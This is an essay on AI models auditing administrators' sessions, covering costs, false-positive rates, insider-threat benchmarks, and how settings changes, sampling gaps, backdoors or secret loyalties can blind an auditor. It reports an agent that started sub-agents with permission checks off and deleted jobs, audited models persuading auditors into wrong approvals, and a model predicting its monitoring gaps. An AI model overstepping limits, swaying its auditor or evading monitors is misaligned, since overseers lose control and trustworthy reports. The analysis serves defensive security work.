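Canale measured model response times of 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per case. At that speed, checking every command would add 3 to 20 minutes to a session of 200 commands. A wrongly blocked command is more disruptive, because somebody has to wake up and review it. In a simulated comparison, human review of every case contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. Letting the system act on the model's verdicts cut the median to 8.9 minutes but contained only 17 attacks. Two of its 16 actions a day affected innocent activity, such as an engineer's work during an incident.

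A rough rule is to hold an action for review if p × H > (1 − p) × D, where p is the chance that it is misconduct, H is the harm that holding it would prevent, and D is the cost of delaying innocent work. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineer is stealing, the mail failure costs $1,000 a minute, and holding the copy would delay the repair by 29 minutes. D is then $29,000, and holding the copy is worthwhile only if the theft would cost more than about $2.9 million. But if she can continue the repair without the file, D is close to zero and the system should probably hold the copy. The rule favours holding a few actions that are hard to reverse, such as exporting data, and reviewing the rest later.

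Hospitals often review access afterward rather than block it, because a refusal could harm a patient and because some trainees change departments every week, which makes precise permissions hard to maintain. Google requires a second person's approval even for emergency access to its most sensitive services. It makes one exception, when staff have locked themselves out, and keeps a full transcript whenever anyone uses it. An auditing model that can block access would need a similar exception, or its failure could shut out the people trying to repair it.

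### What a million sessions would cost

Models are now cheap enough that a company could have one read every administrator session, without statistical screening first. The estimate below uses the list prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* for one million sessions a year. It assumes an average transcript of 40 kilobytes, or about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments used to price model usage), plus 2,000 tokens of instructions and context. A small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, reads every session and passes 2% of them, along with related records, to the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. One in ten of those becomes an alert, which an analyst spends half an hour reviewing at $75 an hour.

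| Stage | Sessions a year | Work per session | Price | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 reads everything | 1,000,000 | 12,000 tokens in, 300 out | $0.10 in, $0.50 out per million tokens | $1,350 |
| Opus 5.5 reads suspicious sessions | 20,000 | 30,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | $4 in, $20 out per million tokens | $3,200 |
| Analysts handle alerts | 2,000 | 30 minutes | $75 an hour | $75,000 |

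The two models together cost $4,550. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait, a discount that would suit later review but not blocking. Giving every session the closer reading would cost $160,000 with Opus 5.5, or $320,000 with Claude Fable 5.2. Having analysts spend ten minutes on each session would cost $12.5 million.

The length of the transcripts is the least certain assumption. If they were ten times as long, the prompts would pass 100,000 tokens, above which Haiku's price is five times as high, and the first stage would cost about $52,000. Splitting each transcript in two would reduce that to roughly $11,000, but the model might then miss a connection between the halves. The estimate also leaves out log storage and the salaries of the engineers who maintain the system. At the original transcript length, the analysts' time costs about 16 times as much as both models combined,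 so a company trying to save money has more reason to cut the number of alerts than the amount of text the models read.

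## How often an AI auditor is right

The analysts in that estimate would spend most of their time on people who had done nothing wrong. How much time they waste depends on the auditor's recall, which is the share of real misconduct it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of innocent actions it flags. An auditor can do well on both and still be wrong in nearly every alert it sends, because misconduct is so rare.

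### Ten malicious sessions in a million

Suppose a company's administrators run 1,000,000 sessions a year and 10 of them are malicious. An auditor with 90% recall flags 9 of the 10. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 innocent sessions, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. At a rate of 0.001%, it flags only about 10 innocent sessions, and nearly half its alerts are real.

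Researchers call the share of alerts that are real *precision*. It follows from three numbers:

precision = (R × b) / (R × b + F × (1 − b))

R is recall, F is the false positive rate, and b is the base rate, the share of sessions that are malicious. When b is tiny, F matters far more than R. In this example, raising recall from 90% to 100% would add one true alert a year. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 900 false alerts a year.

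The classic statement of this point is *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), which argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that detects break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging how likely it is. Axelsson's example, as given in lecture slides from UBC (2012), has a million audit records a day, one or two intrusions that leave ten records each, and a single security officer. With two intrusions, a detector that caught all 20 of those records but wrongly flagged one innocent record in a thousand would also raise about 1,000 false alarms a day.

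The table applies the formula to the million sessions, with 90% recall and half an hour of an analyst's time for each alert.

| False positive rate | False alerts a year | Share of alerts that are real | Analyst hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 0.04% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 505 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% | 55 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% | 10 |

Low precision does not make an auditor useless. At 0.1%, the alerts take about a quarter of one analyst's working year, which is a cheap way to catch nine thieves. The trouble is that an analyst who has just cleared a hundred innocent colleagues in a row may clear the next person without much thought. At 2% the company needs about five full-time analysts, and it questions innocent staff 20,000 times a year. (All of these figures assume that the auditor reads every session, and not just a sample.)

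A company can measure its own false positive rate fairly easily. Nearly all its sessions are innocent, so it can run the auditor for a few months and count the alerts. But to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001%, it would need about 300,000 innocent sessions without an alert. Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many thefts the auditor missed.

### Tests on simulated insiders

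Companies rarely publish their logs, so researchers mostly test auditors on simulated ones. The usual dataset is CERT, from Carnegie Mellon University. Version 5.2 covers 18 months at an imaginary organisation with 2,000 employees, 99 of whom are malicious insiders.

One of the best published results on CERT is from Li and colleagues, who built the voting system at Xiaohongshu. They report 99.3% recall on version 5.2 with a false positive rate of 1.9%, which would still mean about 19,000 false alerts in the million-session example. They also used fewer than 20,000 innocent samples. Even no false positives in 20,000 samples would show only that the actual false positive rate was probably below 0.015%.

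The results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. Li and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 1.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on its own. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) tested the same model on the same version of CERT in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*. In one of their set-ups, the false positive rate was 67% and recall was only 73%.

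Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of innocent examples. Alghamdi and colleagues cut each insider's log into windows of ten events. One model scored each window for 17 kinds of risk, such as USB drive use, and a model then read the scores in order and decided which windows were malicious. The innocent windows came from the same insiders, just before and after their thefts, and a window counted as malicious if at least one of its ten events was. This test is harder than telling a thief's log from a random colleague's, and arguably more useful, since an analyst has to work out which of a person's actions were wrong.

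Alghamdi and colleagues' best combination of models had 94.5% recall and 48.6% precision. That precision is only slightly better than the 46% a program would get by flagging every window, since 46% of the windows in the test were malicious. The published figures imply that the system flagged about 86% of the innocent windows. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that precision would be lower on a realistic stream of logs. They used fairly small open models, and stronger ones might do much better.

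A model can easily get high recall by suspecting nearly everyone. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, simulated 51 days at a company and gave the logs to ten models. All ten caught both insiders who counted towards the main ranking. In a period before any misconduct had begun, most of the models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. Li and colleagues had also found that this model flagged 63–64% of innocent samples on CERT when they gave every model the same prompt.

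With only two insiders, perfect recall means little, because an auditor that catches half of all insiders would catch both of them a quarter of the time. Flynt's records also contain helpful fields that a real log might lack. For example, the record of one theft's last stage gives the day the theft began. A third problem employee, who had carelessly left a password in shared code, did not count towards the ranking. The main screening step required two suspicious signals, and he produced only one.

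A smaller test shows why accuracy is a poor measure when misconduct is rare. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on 385 log entries, four of them threats. A program that labeled every entry innocent would have been 99% accurate without finding any threats. Both models found all four, but one had a false alarm rate slightly above 10%, or about 38 false alarms.

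### Blaming the victim

The most worrying mistake in Flynt's test concerns an innocent employee called Chris. A malicious colleague, Jax, phoned Chris and tricked him into giving up access to his account. Seventeen minutes after the call, someone logged in to it from an unfamiliar computer on a home internet connection. Chris normally logged in from the office and approved the login on his phone, and he was working as usual that day.

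All ten models connected the call to the login, but only two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, concluded that Chris was the victim. The other eight had the evidence that should have cleared him but called him suspicious or a likely threat. Asking one of those eight to check another's verdict would not have helped him.

Attackers are likely to target administrators' accounts because they are so powerful. An auditor may therefore correctly detect that an account was misused but accuse the administrator instead of the attacker, and a benchmark that scores only detection would count that as a success.

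### Thefts that use valid access

Administrators also rarely need to break into anything. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026), who work at the security vendor Legion Security, tested AI agents on 74 attack scenarios in simulated companies. Each agent received a short alert, then searched the company's records to work out what had happened, using up to 20 calls to a language model. The main tests used GPT-5.5. Two of the weakest results were on thefts by people who already had access.

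Across all the scenarios, the agents reported 82–88% of the addresses and domains connected with the attack, and 61–72% of those they reported were connected with it. They did worse when an employee downloaded many files before resigning, reaching only 52–72% of the conclusions that a competent investigator should reach and coming across 50–66% of the relevant events. For theft of source code, they reached 57–83% of the conclusions. No single action in these cases was forbidden, so the agents had to notice that the amount, the time or the choice of files was unusual for that person. Amouyal and colleagues found that the agents did not do this reliably.

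Slow attacks caused similar trouble. When attackers diverted invoices through ordinary-looking emails over several weeks, some agents reached only 38% of the expected conclusions. The number of innocent events that resembled attacks mattered much less. Tripling it lowered the precision of one agent's reported clues from 69% to 67%.

Every investigation in these tests starts with an alert about a real attack, which favors the agents. The tests therefore do not measure how often a careful insider would trigger an alert, or how many innocent employees the agents would accuse after a false one.

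### What CERT leaves out

The CERT dataset is synthetic, and its insiders follow scripts, but *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes it as a real enterprise dataset and treats results on it as evidence of how the paper's system would work elsewhere. The system, which correlates several kinds of log, had 81.4% recall and 57.6% precision for individual people on version 4.2. That version has 70 insiders, so the system caught about 57 of them and wrongly accused about 42 other people.

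Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, asked five security specialists to rate the realism of log entries from 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78, while a dataset from a competition between human participants averaged 4.25. The timing of activity in CERT looks fairly normal, but most of its text is meaningless, such as a sample email that rambles about the ballet *Sylvia*. Being able to read a stated reason helps a language model little on such text, so CERT may understate how well these models would do on real logs.

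In other ways, CERT probably overstates how accurate detectors are. Yu and colleagues trained four older kinds of detector on CERT and tested them on logs from their own simulated companies, where the detectors typically flagged all the innocent activity. A detector can evidently learn patterns specific to CERT's simulator instead of the signs of theft. CERT has also been public for years, so a language model's training data may include descriptions of the scenarios.

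CERT covers logins, files, emails, websites and removable devices. Its biggest gap for auditing administrators is that it doesn't record the commands they type or the requests for emergency access that might explain those commands. Flynt adds that it leaves out logs from central login services and attacks in which one employee deceives another. CERT's insiders also never study the auditor and adapt. The newer simulations fill some of these gaps, but people still wrote the rules that the simulated thieves follow.

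### Unusual people and unusual actions

A detector may also flag someone for who they are instead of what they did. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a language model on CERT records of employees with no recorded misuse. The detector scored each new day by how badly the model predicted the text describing it. That text included the person's actions and details such as their place in the organisation and simulated personality scores.

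When the score covered all of the text, a day of misuse outscored one of the same person's normal days 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the score covered only the person's actions, this rose to 85%. The usual test for detectors rarely makes this comparison, because 99.5% of its comparisons are between different people's days. A detector could therefore do well on the test and still give an administrator with an unusual job high scores all year.

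Explanations of the score were no more reliable than the score itself. Angdembay removed the patterns of internal activity that seemed to explain the model's flags. The model's predictions of people's behaviour then got worse, but no more so on days of misuse than on normal days. In further tests, fairly small changes in how Angdembay chose the comparison could greatly shrink or reverse the apparent effect.

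These results concern detectors that produce a score. Angdembay writes that "an alert is not evidence of misconduct," and the same is true of a written finding that cites log entries. Such a finding is easier to check than a score, but its stated reasons may not be what led to the verdict.

### Evidence from real workplaces

Hospitals have for many years used software to review employees' access to patient records. Much of the evidence is old, and little of it measures accuracy. A 2011 study by Fabbri and LeFevre measured how many accesses software could explain, not how many snooping employees it could catch.

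*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* covers 444 employees at a large academic medical centre whom the monitoring system flagged between January and July 2018 for opening the records of patients they were not treating. That is about two employees a day, few enough for a small team to follow up. The system emailed 219 of them a warning the same night, and the other 225 served as a comparison group. The trial tested the warning and took the flags as correct, so it cannot provide a false positive rate. The email told staff that they had opened a record "without a known work-related purpose", which is careful wording because a purpose can exist without appearing in any database.

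A 2021 review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, found 18 relevant studies among 130 candidates and tried several older machine-learning methods on simulated hospital logs. For spotting anomalies, one method had the best precision, at 65.5%, and another had the best recall, at 97.7%. Testing on real logs was still rare in 2026, according to *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*.

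The closest thing to a real workplace test of language models is the one at Xiaohongshu. Li and colleagues used 10,000 alerts that Microsoft's security software had raised there between September and November 2024. They estimated that the system would spare staff from reviewing about 90% of the samples, but they gave no figure for recall. The estimated saving would be the same even if some of the discarded samples recorded real attacks.

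No public study establishes how often a current language model would catch a real administrator misusing access, or how many innocent administrators it would flag. The rates in the million-session example are assumptions. The 0.001% rate is about two thousand times lower than the best rate Li and colleagues measured on CERT.

### When the audited party can reply

Since most alerts will concern innocent people, the auditing system needs a quick way to clear them, and the obvious one is to ask them to explain what they did. The mail engineer's case ended when she explained why she had copied the billing file and her manager confirmed it. But a thief will have an explanation too, and text written by the person under audit can sway a language model.

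Rohit Krishnan tested this in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026), using AI models as both the auditor and the audited. He built 150 borderline cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and the disclosures that accompany new AI models. In each case, one model had made a decision and had some evidence for it, but less than the written policy required. An auditing model read the file and gave a private verdict. In most versions of the test, the other model could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. A scorer checked whether the reply contained any new evidence.

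In one case, a model proposed certifying an AI system for launch. The system had met its overall target but had done badly for some small-business customers, and under the policy, such weaknesses mattered unless someone had disclosed them or approved a fix. The auditor objected. The first model conceded that its evidence was incomplete, but argued that certification with a disclosure was reasonable and that follow-up testing could deal with the weakness. Arguments like this sometimes turned the auditor's objection into a caveat on an approval.

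The auditor wrongly approved 0 of 25 cases when the audited model could not reply. When the model could reply, it persuaded the auditor to wrongly approve 12% of cases without offering new evidence. Krishnan then reminded the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence, urgency or polish in place of evidence, and the rate fell to 4%. The remaining failures were all in the AI disclosure cases, particularly where the auditor had the raw evidence and the audited model could read the auditor's full reasoning.

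The comparison is based on few cases. If the true rate without a reply were also 12%, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no false approvals in 25 cases. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and other models might be easier or harder to persuade.

### What carries over to human administrators

Krishnan's auditor was a language model reading someone's argument for approval, and a model auditing an administrator would similarly be reading the administrator's explanation. It makes little difference that a human sent the text, particularly since the human can ask an AI to draft it.

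Human administrators might be more persuasive than an audited model in some ways. The audited model in the certification case admitted the gap in its evidence, whereas a thief can lie about such a gap. An administrator also knows which excuses sound normal in that workplace. However, the company can check a false claim about a support ticket or a manager's approval, and an administrator caught lying may lose their job. Many questions about logs are also more factual than Krishnan's. It is usually easier to settle whether an incident required a certain file than whether a weakness is serious enough to delay a launch. His results after the reminder weakly suggest that persuasion works best on questions of interpretation.

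An administrator can start persuading the auditing model before there is an alert. The model reads the reason given for emergency access, the ticket description and the comments in a script, and the administrator may have written all three. Removing this text would protect the model from persuasion, but it would also remove much of what lets a language model recognise innocent work.

Many designs avoid part of the problem by having a human analyst hear the explanation. But people can also be persuaded. In the Aragoncillo case, the security officer found an innocent explanation without asking for one.

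### Keeping evidence and argument apart

Krishnan considers a rule for limiting persuasion. If the auditor objects that a required fact lacks support, it may approve only after it receives evidence of that fact, or after it openly withdraws the requirement and explains why. A reply that only describes the same facts more favorably is not grounds for approval.

He also doubts that the rule would work. It is very strict, and it requires someone to foresee what will count as evidence, which defeats much of the purpose of using a language model. Sometimes a better analysis of the same facts should change an auditor's conclusion. The auditors that blamed Chris, for example, needed only a better reading of the existing logs.

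The rule seems more practical for auditing administrators than for Krishnan's policy disputes, because the evidence is often a record that the administrator cannot edit. The engineer's explanation was an argument about facts the analyst already had, while her manager's confirmation was evidence, and waiting for it did little harm. An explanation can also help the auditor find evidence, for instance by naming an earlier repair that used the same file, but it doesn't count as proof itself. If an argument changes the model's verdict and no new record supports the change, the system could keep both verdicts and pass the case to a person. That person could still accept a good argument, and a bad one would be less likely to close a case unnoticed.

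Limiting what the administrator sees of the auditor's reasoning would also help, given where Krishnan's remaining failures occurred. But innocent people can hardly answer an accusation without knowing what it is. A question such as "Why did you copy this file?" may be a fair compromise in simple cases, though probably not when someone could lose their job.

Every one of Krishnan's cases deserved an objection, so his experiment measured only the harm that replies can do. A rough calculation suggests that the benefit could be much larger. Suppose that, for the auditor with 9 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, replies clear 90% of the innocent people, which is a guess, and 12% of the thieves, as in Krishnan's test. About 8 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain. The company would miss about one thief in nine, but the share of its alerts that are real would rise from under 1% to about 7%.

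## Settings that change what the auditor sees and reports

An auditor's recall and false positive rate depend on its settings as well as its model. An operator who wants the auditor to miss something can change what it reads, what instructions it gets or where its alerts go. Altering the model's weights would also work but takes more skill. People also change settings for honest reasons, such as saving money or reducing false alarms, and those changes can do just as much damage.

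Companies divide up the work differently, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Setting | Who usually controls it | What others notice after a change | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which logs feed the auditor | Engineers who run the log store, and the owners of each system | Fewer events from one source, as when a machine retires | A change in the log store's settings, or nothing there if the source itself stopped sending |
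| Share of actions sampled | Security engineers | Fewer alerts and a smaller bill | One changed number |
| Written instructions | Engineers who maintain the auditing model | Different verdicts on similar cases, which could be chance | Old and new wording, if the company keeps both |
| Exempted accounts | Security engineers, at other teams' request | No alerts about the account | An entry in a list, ideally with a reason and an end date |
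| Alert threshold | Security engineers or the analysts' manager | Fewer alerts, with the weaker ones missing | One changed number |
| Alert recipients | Whoever runs the ticket or messaging system | The old recipient stops getting alerts | An entry in that other system's log |
| Retention period | Log-store engineers, with legal advice | Nothing, until someone needs an old entry | One changed number, but the old entries are gone |

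The usual symptom of a change to these settings is fewer alerts. A company would also see fewer alerts if its staff were behaving well, or if an engineer had fixed a noisy rule.

A small change to a setting can determine whether a case is opened. The mail engineer's risk score of 0.8 opened a case only because the threshold was 0.7. If someone had raised the threshold to 0.85 the week before, neither the language model nor an analyst would have looked at her. Krishnan's reminder to stay independent made his auditor harder to persuade, so deleting a line like that from the instructions might well undo the gain. An operator could also add a line telling the model to expect large copies of customer records during a database move, and that line might stay in the instructions for months after the move is finished.

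Even an honest search can miss incidents if it leaves out some logs, however well the auditing model judges the rest. In 2026 Anthropic scanned records of its models' cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the real internet and caused harm. The scan did not cover one set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

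A gap in coverage can also leave investigators without the evidence they need afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), as summarised in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

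The log retention period limits what anyone can piece together later. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because it has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests. That policy concerns customers, but the same reasoning applies to administrators. If an administrator steals one file a month, a log that goes back 30 days will usually show only one theft.

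### How much a sample catches

An auditor that reads only some of the logs can still catch people who misbehave often. Suppose the system selects each action for reading with probability p, and the model recognises misconduct with probability r when it reads it. The chance of catching any one bad action is then pr, and the chance of missing it is 1 − pr. If someone takes k bad actions and the chances are independent, the auditor misses all of them with probability (1 − pr)^k. So:

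chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − pr)^k

Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents shows how much p can vary within one company. According to the company's description, quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), two Claude models check agents' actions after the fact for most internal users. They do not check commands that employees type themselves. The table applies the formula to the published sampling rates, assuming r is 0.9. An agent scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

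| Traffic | Share read | Chance of catching one bad action | Chance of catching at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | 100% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Tool actions that might have an impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | 25% | 22.5% | 99% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 4.5% | 60% |
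| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 0.18% | 3.5% |
| An extra sample of all traffic, taken inconsistently | 0.02% | 0.018% | 0.4% |

At a 25% sampling rate, someone who takes 20 bad actions is very unlikely to escape detection. At 0.2%, they could take about 385 before the auditor had an even chance of catching one. Sampling offers little protection against an administrator who needs to copy a database only once.

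The formula overstates the chance of catching a thief if the model's mistakes are not independent. Suppose r is 0.9 because 90% of thieves use methods that the model always recognises and the other 10% use methods that it never does. Reading a quarter of 20 actions then catches a thief about 90% of the time, not 99%, and the other thieves escape however many times they act. If the system samples whole sessions instead of single actions, and the thief does everything in one session, a 25% sampling rate gives only about a 25% chance of a catch. With AI agents, sampling can reveal a larger share of the work than the sampling rate, because an agent's later inputs often repeat its earlier work. This may be why about half of the text from agent scaffolds reaches the monitor that reads both inputs and outputs, even though that monitor samples only a quarter of the relevant actions.

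Later stages of review also affect r. At Anthropic, a second stage filters the flags and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who review about 50 a week by hand. According to thezvi, this stage reduces false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discards most of the true positives. If a filter like this cut r from 0.9 to 0.45, the chance of catching at least one of 20 actions would fall from 99% to 91% with a 25% sample, and from 3.5% to 1.8% with a 0.2% sample.

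The calculation also assumes that the thief cannot tell which actions the system will sample. An administrator who can read the settings could steal where sampling is lightest. Anthropic acknowledges that an AI model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic sensibly left the details of the system's most serious weaknesses out of the public report, but the employees who maintain such a system will generally know its weaknesses.

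An auditor that starts reading far fewer sessions can seem more accurate to a manager who sees only the number of alerts. The earlier company had a million administrator sessions a year and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If its auditor read a quarter of the sessions, it would send about 250 false alerts a year. If it read only 0.2% of them, it would send about two, but the share of its alerts that were real would be no higher.

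*Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Administrators who evade monitoring on purpose are a harder problem. The earlier cost estimate suggests that a company can afford to read all of its administrators' sessions.

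### A switch that also turned off its own record

The most instructive failure in Anthropic's August report concerns classifiers, small AI systems that block conversations in which a model might help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic began releasing models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 no classifier checked the exchanges on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

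The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) traces the disabled filters to a flag meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received nothing from these platforms, just as they would have if nobody had asked a dangerous question. The only way to find out whether anyone had was to go back to the raw transcripts.

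The gap mattered because most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and their screening was often too weak to keep out the people the classifiers were meant to stop. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so the company can fix the problem. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations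 could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

This is fairly reassuring, and Anthropic adds that most of the conversations were too short to have helped anyone much. But any dangerous conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag would not have been among the 62. The random sample is also small. Even if all 30 red-teaming transcripts were harmless, about 30 of the other 348 could still have been a problem. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere without its knowledge. It also raised its estimate of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its report that month had not considered these platforms.

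The case shows that one setting can disable a check and remove the evidence that it is off, and that a company which takes safety seriously can miss this for eleven months. There is no sign that anyone set the flag maliciously. The classifiers were screening contractors' conversations, but a system that audits administrators would have the same weakness if exempting an account also stopped the system from recording what it would have flagged. Anthropic could investigate only because it had kept the transcripts, most of which would have been deleted under a 30-day retention period.

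The August report also describes filters that were supposed to keep certain transcripts out of Claude's training data. The filters were misconfigured and removed nothing for several generations of models, partly because different teams misunderstood how the filtering was supposed to work. Staff discovered the problem while investigating odd behaviour in a recent model, not because of an alarm.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

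xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a more visible problem with its chatbot Grok. Grok follows a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users found a line in it telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI removed it.

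Three months later, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. On May 15, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI said this broke company policy, but did not name the person responsible.

xAI already had a review process for changes to the prompt, and the person had got around it. The company announced three responses. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could see each change. It would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that its automated systems missed.

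These controls did not prevent another failure in July, when Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model received a post, and said the problem lasted 16 hours. The language model had not changed. Reviewing the main prompt is therefore not enough if other software can add to it or alter what the model reads.

Grok was not auditing anyone either, and its answers were public, so thousands of people could see within hours that something was wrong. An auditing system sends its findings to only a few people, and if someone tells it to ignore an account, those people get no alert about it. Anthropic's classifier gap is probably a better guide to how long that could last. Publishing the prompt is also harder for an auditor, since it could show thieves what to avoid, though the company could still show it to an outside reviewer in confidence.

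### Approving changes to the auditor

The usual remedy is to require two people for every change and to keep a separate record of it. The company stores the auditor's settings in a file. One person proposes a change and explains it, another approves it, and the software that updates the live system accepts only approved versions. The software then sends the old and new settings, both people's names and the time to a store that the operators cannot edit, preferably a tamper-evident log.

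Large companies already have most of the tools needed to control changes to these settings. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to define all new production infrastructure in code, have its security team review changes to it, and require several people to authorise access to model weights. By August 2026, according to ai.rud.is, the company listed two-party approval for access to weights among ten security controls, although it had redacted caveats on six of them.

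Changing a setting should not stop the log that records it. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends keeping logs running whatever position a switch is in, and having an independent service issue a receipt for each task that records the version of the settings in force. Software can then compare the number of tasks going in with the number coming out. If the login service counted 10,000 administrator sessions last week and the auditor produced verdicts on 9,200, someone has to account for the other 800. This comparison would reveal a disconnected log or an exempted account, but not a raised threshold, because the auditor would still return a verdict on every session.

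Approval can fail because the second person doesn't understand the change. A reviewer may agree to exempt a backup account because it raises 40 false alarms a night, without realising that six administrators can log in to it. Gradual changes are also easy to miss. Five increases of 0.03 could each look like routine tuning, but together they would raise the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85, the level at which the mail engineer's case would never have opened. It would help reviewers to see the total effect of changes since the last independent test and a list of recent cases that the new setting would have dropped.

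The reviewer may be a model rather than a person. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review proposed code changes, and thezvi infers that humans no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. If the same operators control both the reviewing model and the auditing model, the reviewing model's approval does not provide the independence that a second person is supposed to add, even though the model may spot more mistakes than a tired colleague would.

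Two people can also collude, or one can pressure the other, especially if both belong to the small team that runs the auditor. Some security plans do not cover the most capable insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its safety policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its main security standard must stop. That standard concerns the theft of model weights, but an administrator skilled enough to be excluded might also know how to bypass change approval.

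Some important changes do not pass through the settings file. A database owner can change the format of its log so that the auditor can no longer read the entries, even though the feed is still connected. A manager can add someone to the on-call schedule, which gives that person an innocent reason for late-night access. Emergencies create another way around the process, because one person must be able to switch the auditor off alone if it starts blocking urgent repairs at 3 a.m. The company can limit that power by making the shutoff expire after an hour and immediately notifying someone outside the team.

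Someone still has to read the record of changes, but this is a far smaller job than reading what administrators do. If operators make five changes a week and each takes ten minutes to check, an outside reviewer needs about 43 hours a year. The reviewer also has to see the settings that are actually running, because a change that bypasses the approval process, as happened at xAI, may not appear in the record.

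## What can be trained into an auditing model

Training an auditing model to ignore an account is harder to detect than adding the account to a list of exemptions, which a reviewer can read. The model's weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and ordinary retraining changes many of them. A reviewer who compared the old and new files could tell that someone had retrained the model, but not what they had taught it. The timing would not look odd either, because companies often update models for good reasons.

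Overall accuracy would barely change either. Suppose a company has 500 administrators, and its auditor catches 90% of thefts by 499 of them and none by the remaining one. If all 500 are equally likely to steal, the share of all thefts it catches falls from 90% to 89.8%. A tester would need to stage roughly 110,000 thefts under randomly chosen administrators' names to tell that drop from chance.

### Accidents, backdoors and loyalties

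An auditing model can have a blind spot that nobody planned. For example, backup administrators copy huge amounts of data at night, and if the model's training data included few thefts by such people, it may treat all their copying as routine and overlook a large theft. Any backup administrator who discovers the blind spot can exploit it. The eight models that accused Chris, the employee whose colleague had tricked him, probably had a similar blind spot.

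Someone may instead train a backdoor into the model, so that it clears any session containing a particular phrase and otherwise behaves normally. Anyone who learns the phrase can use the backdoor, including people the trainer never meant to help.

An auditing model may also have a secret loyalty to one administrator. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term when somebody has deliberately caused a model to advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who run, audit or use it. These loyalties vary in how often they affect the model's behaviour and in how much freedom the model has to choose what to do. A model that only ignores one person's thefts is at the narrow end on both counts, and is hard to distinguish from a backdoor triggered by that person's name. At the broad end, a model might look for ways to help the administrator, such as accusing a rival or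 writing a weak finding when it cannot avoid reporting a case.

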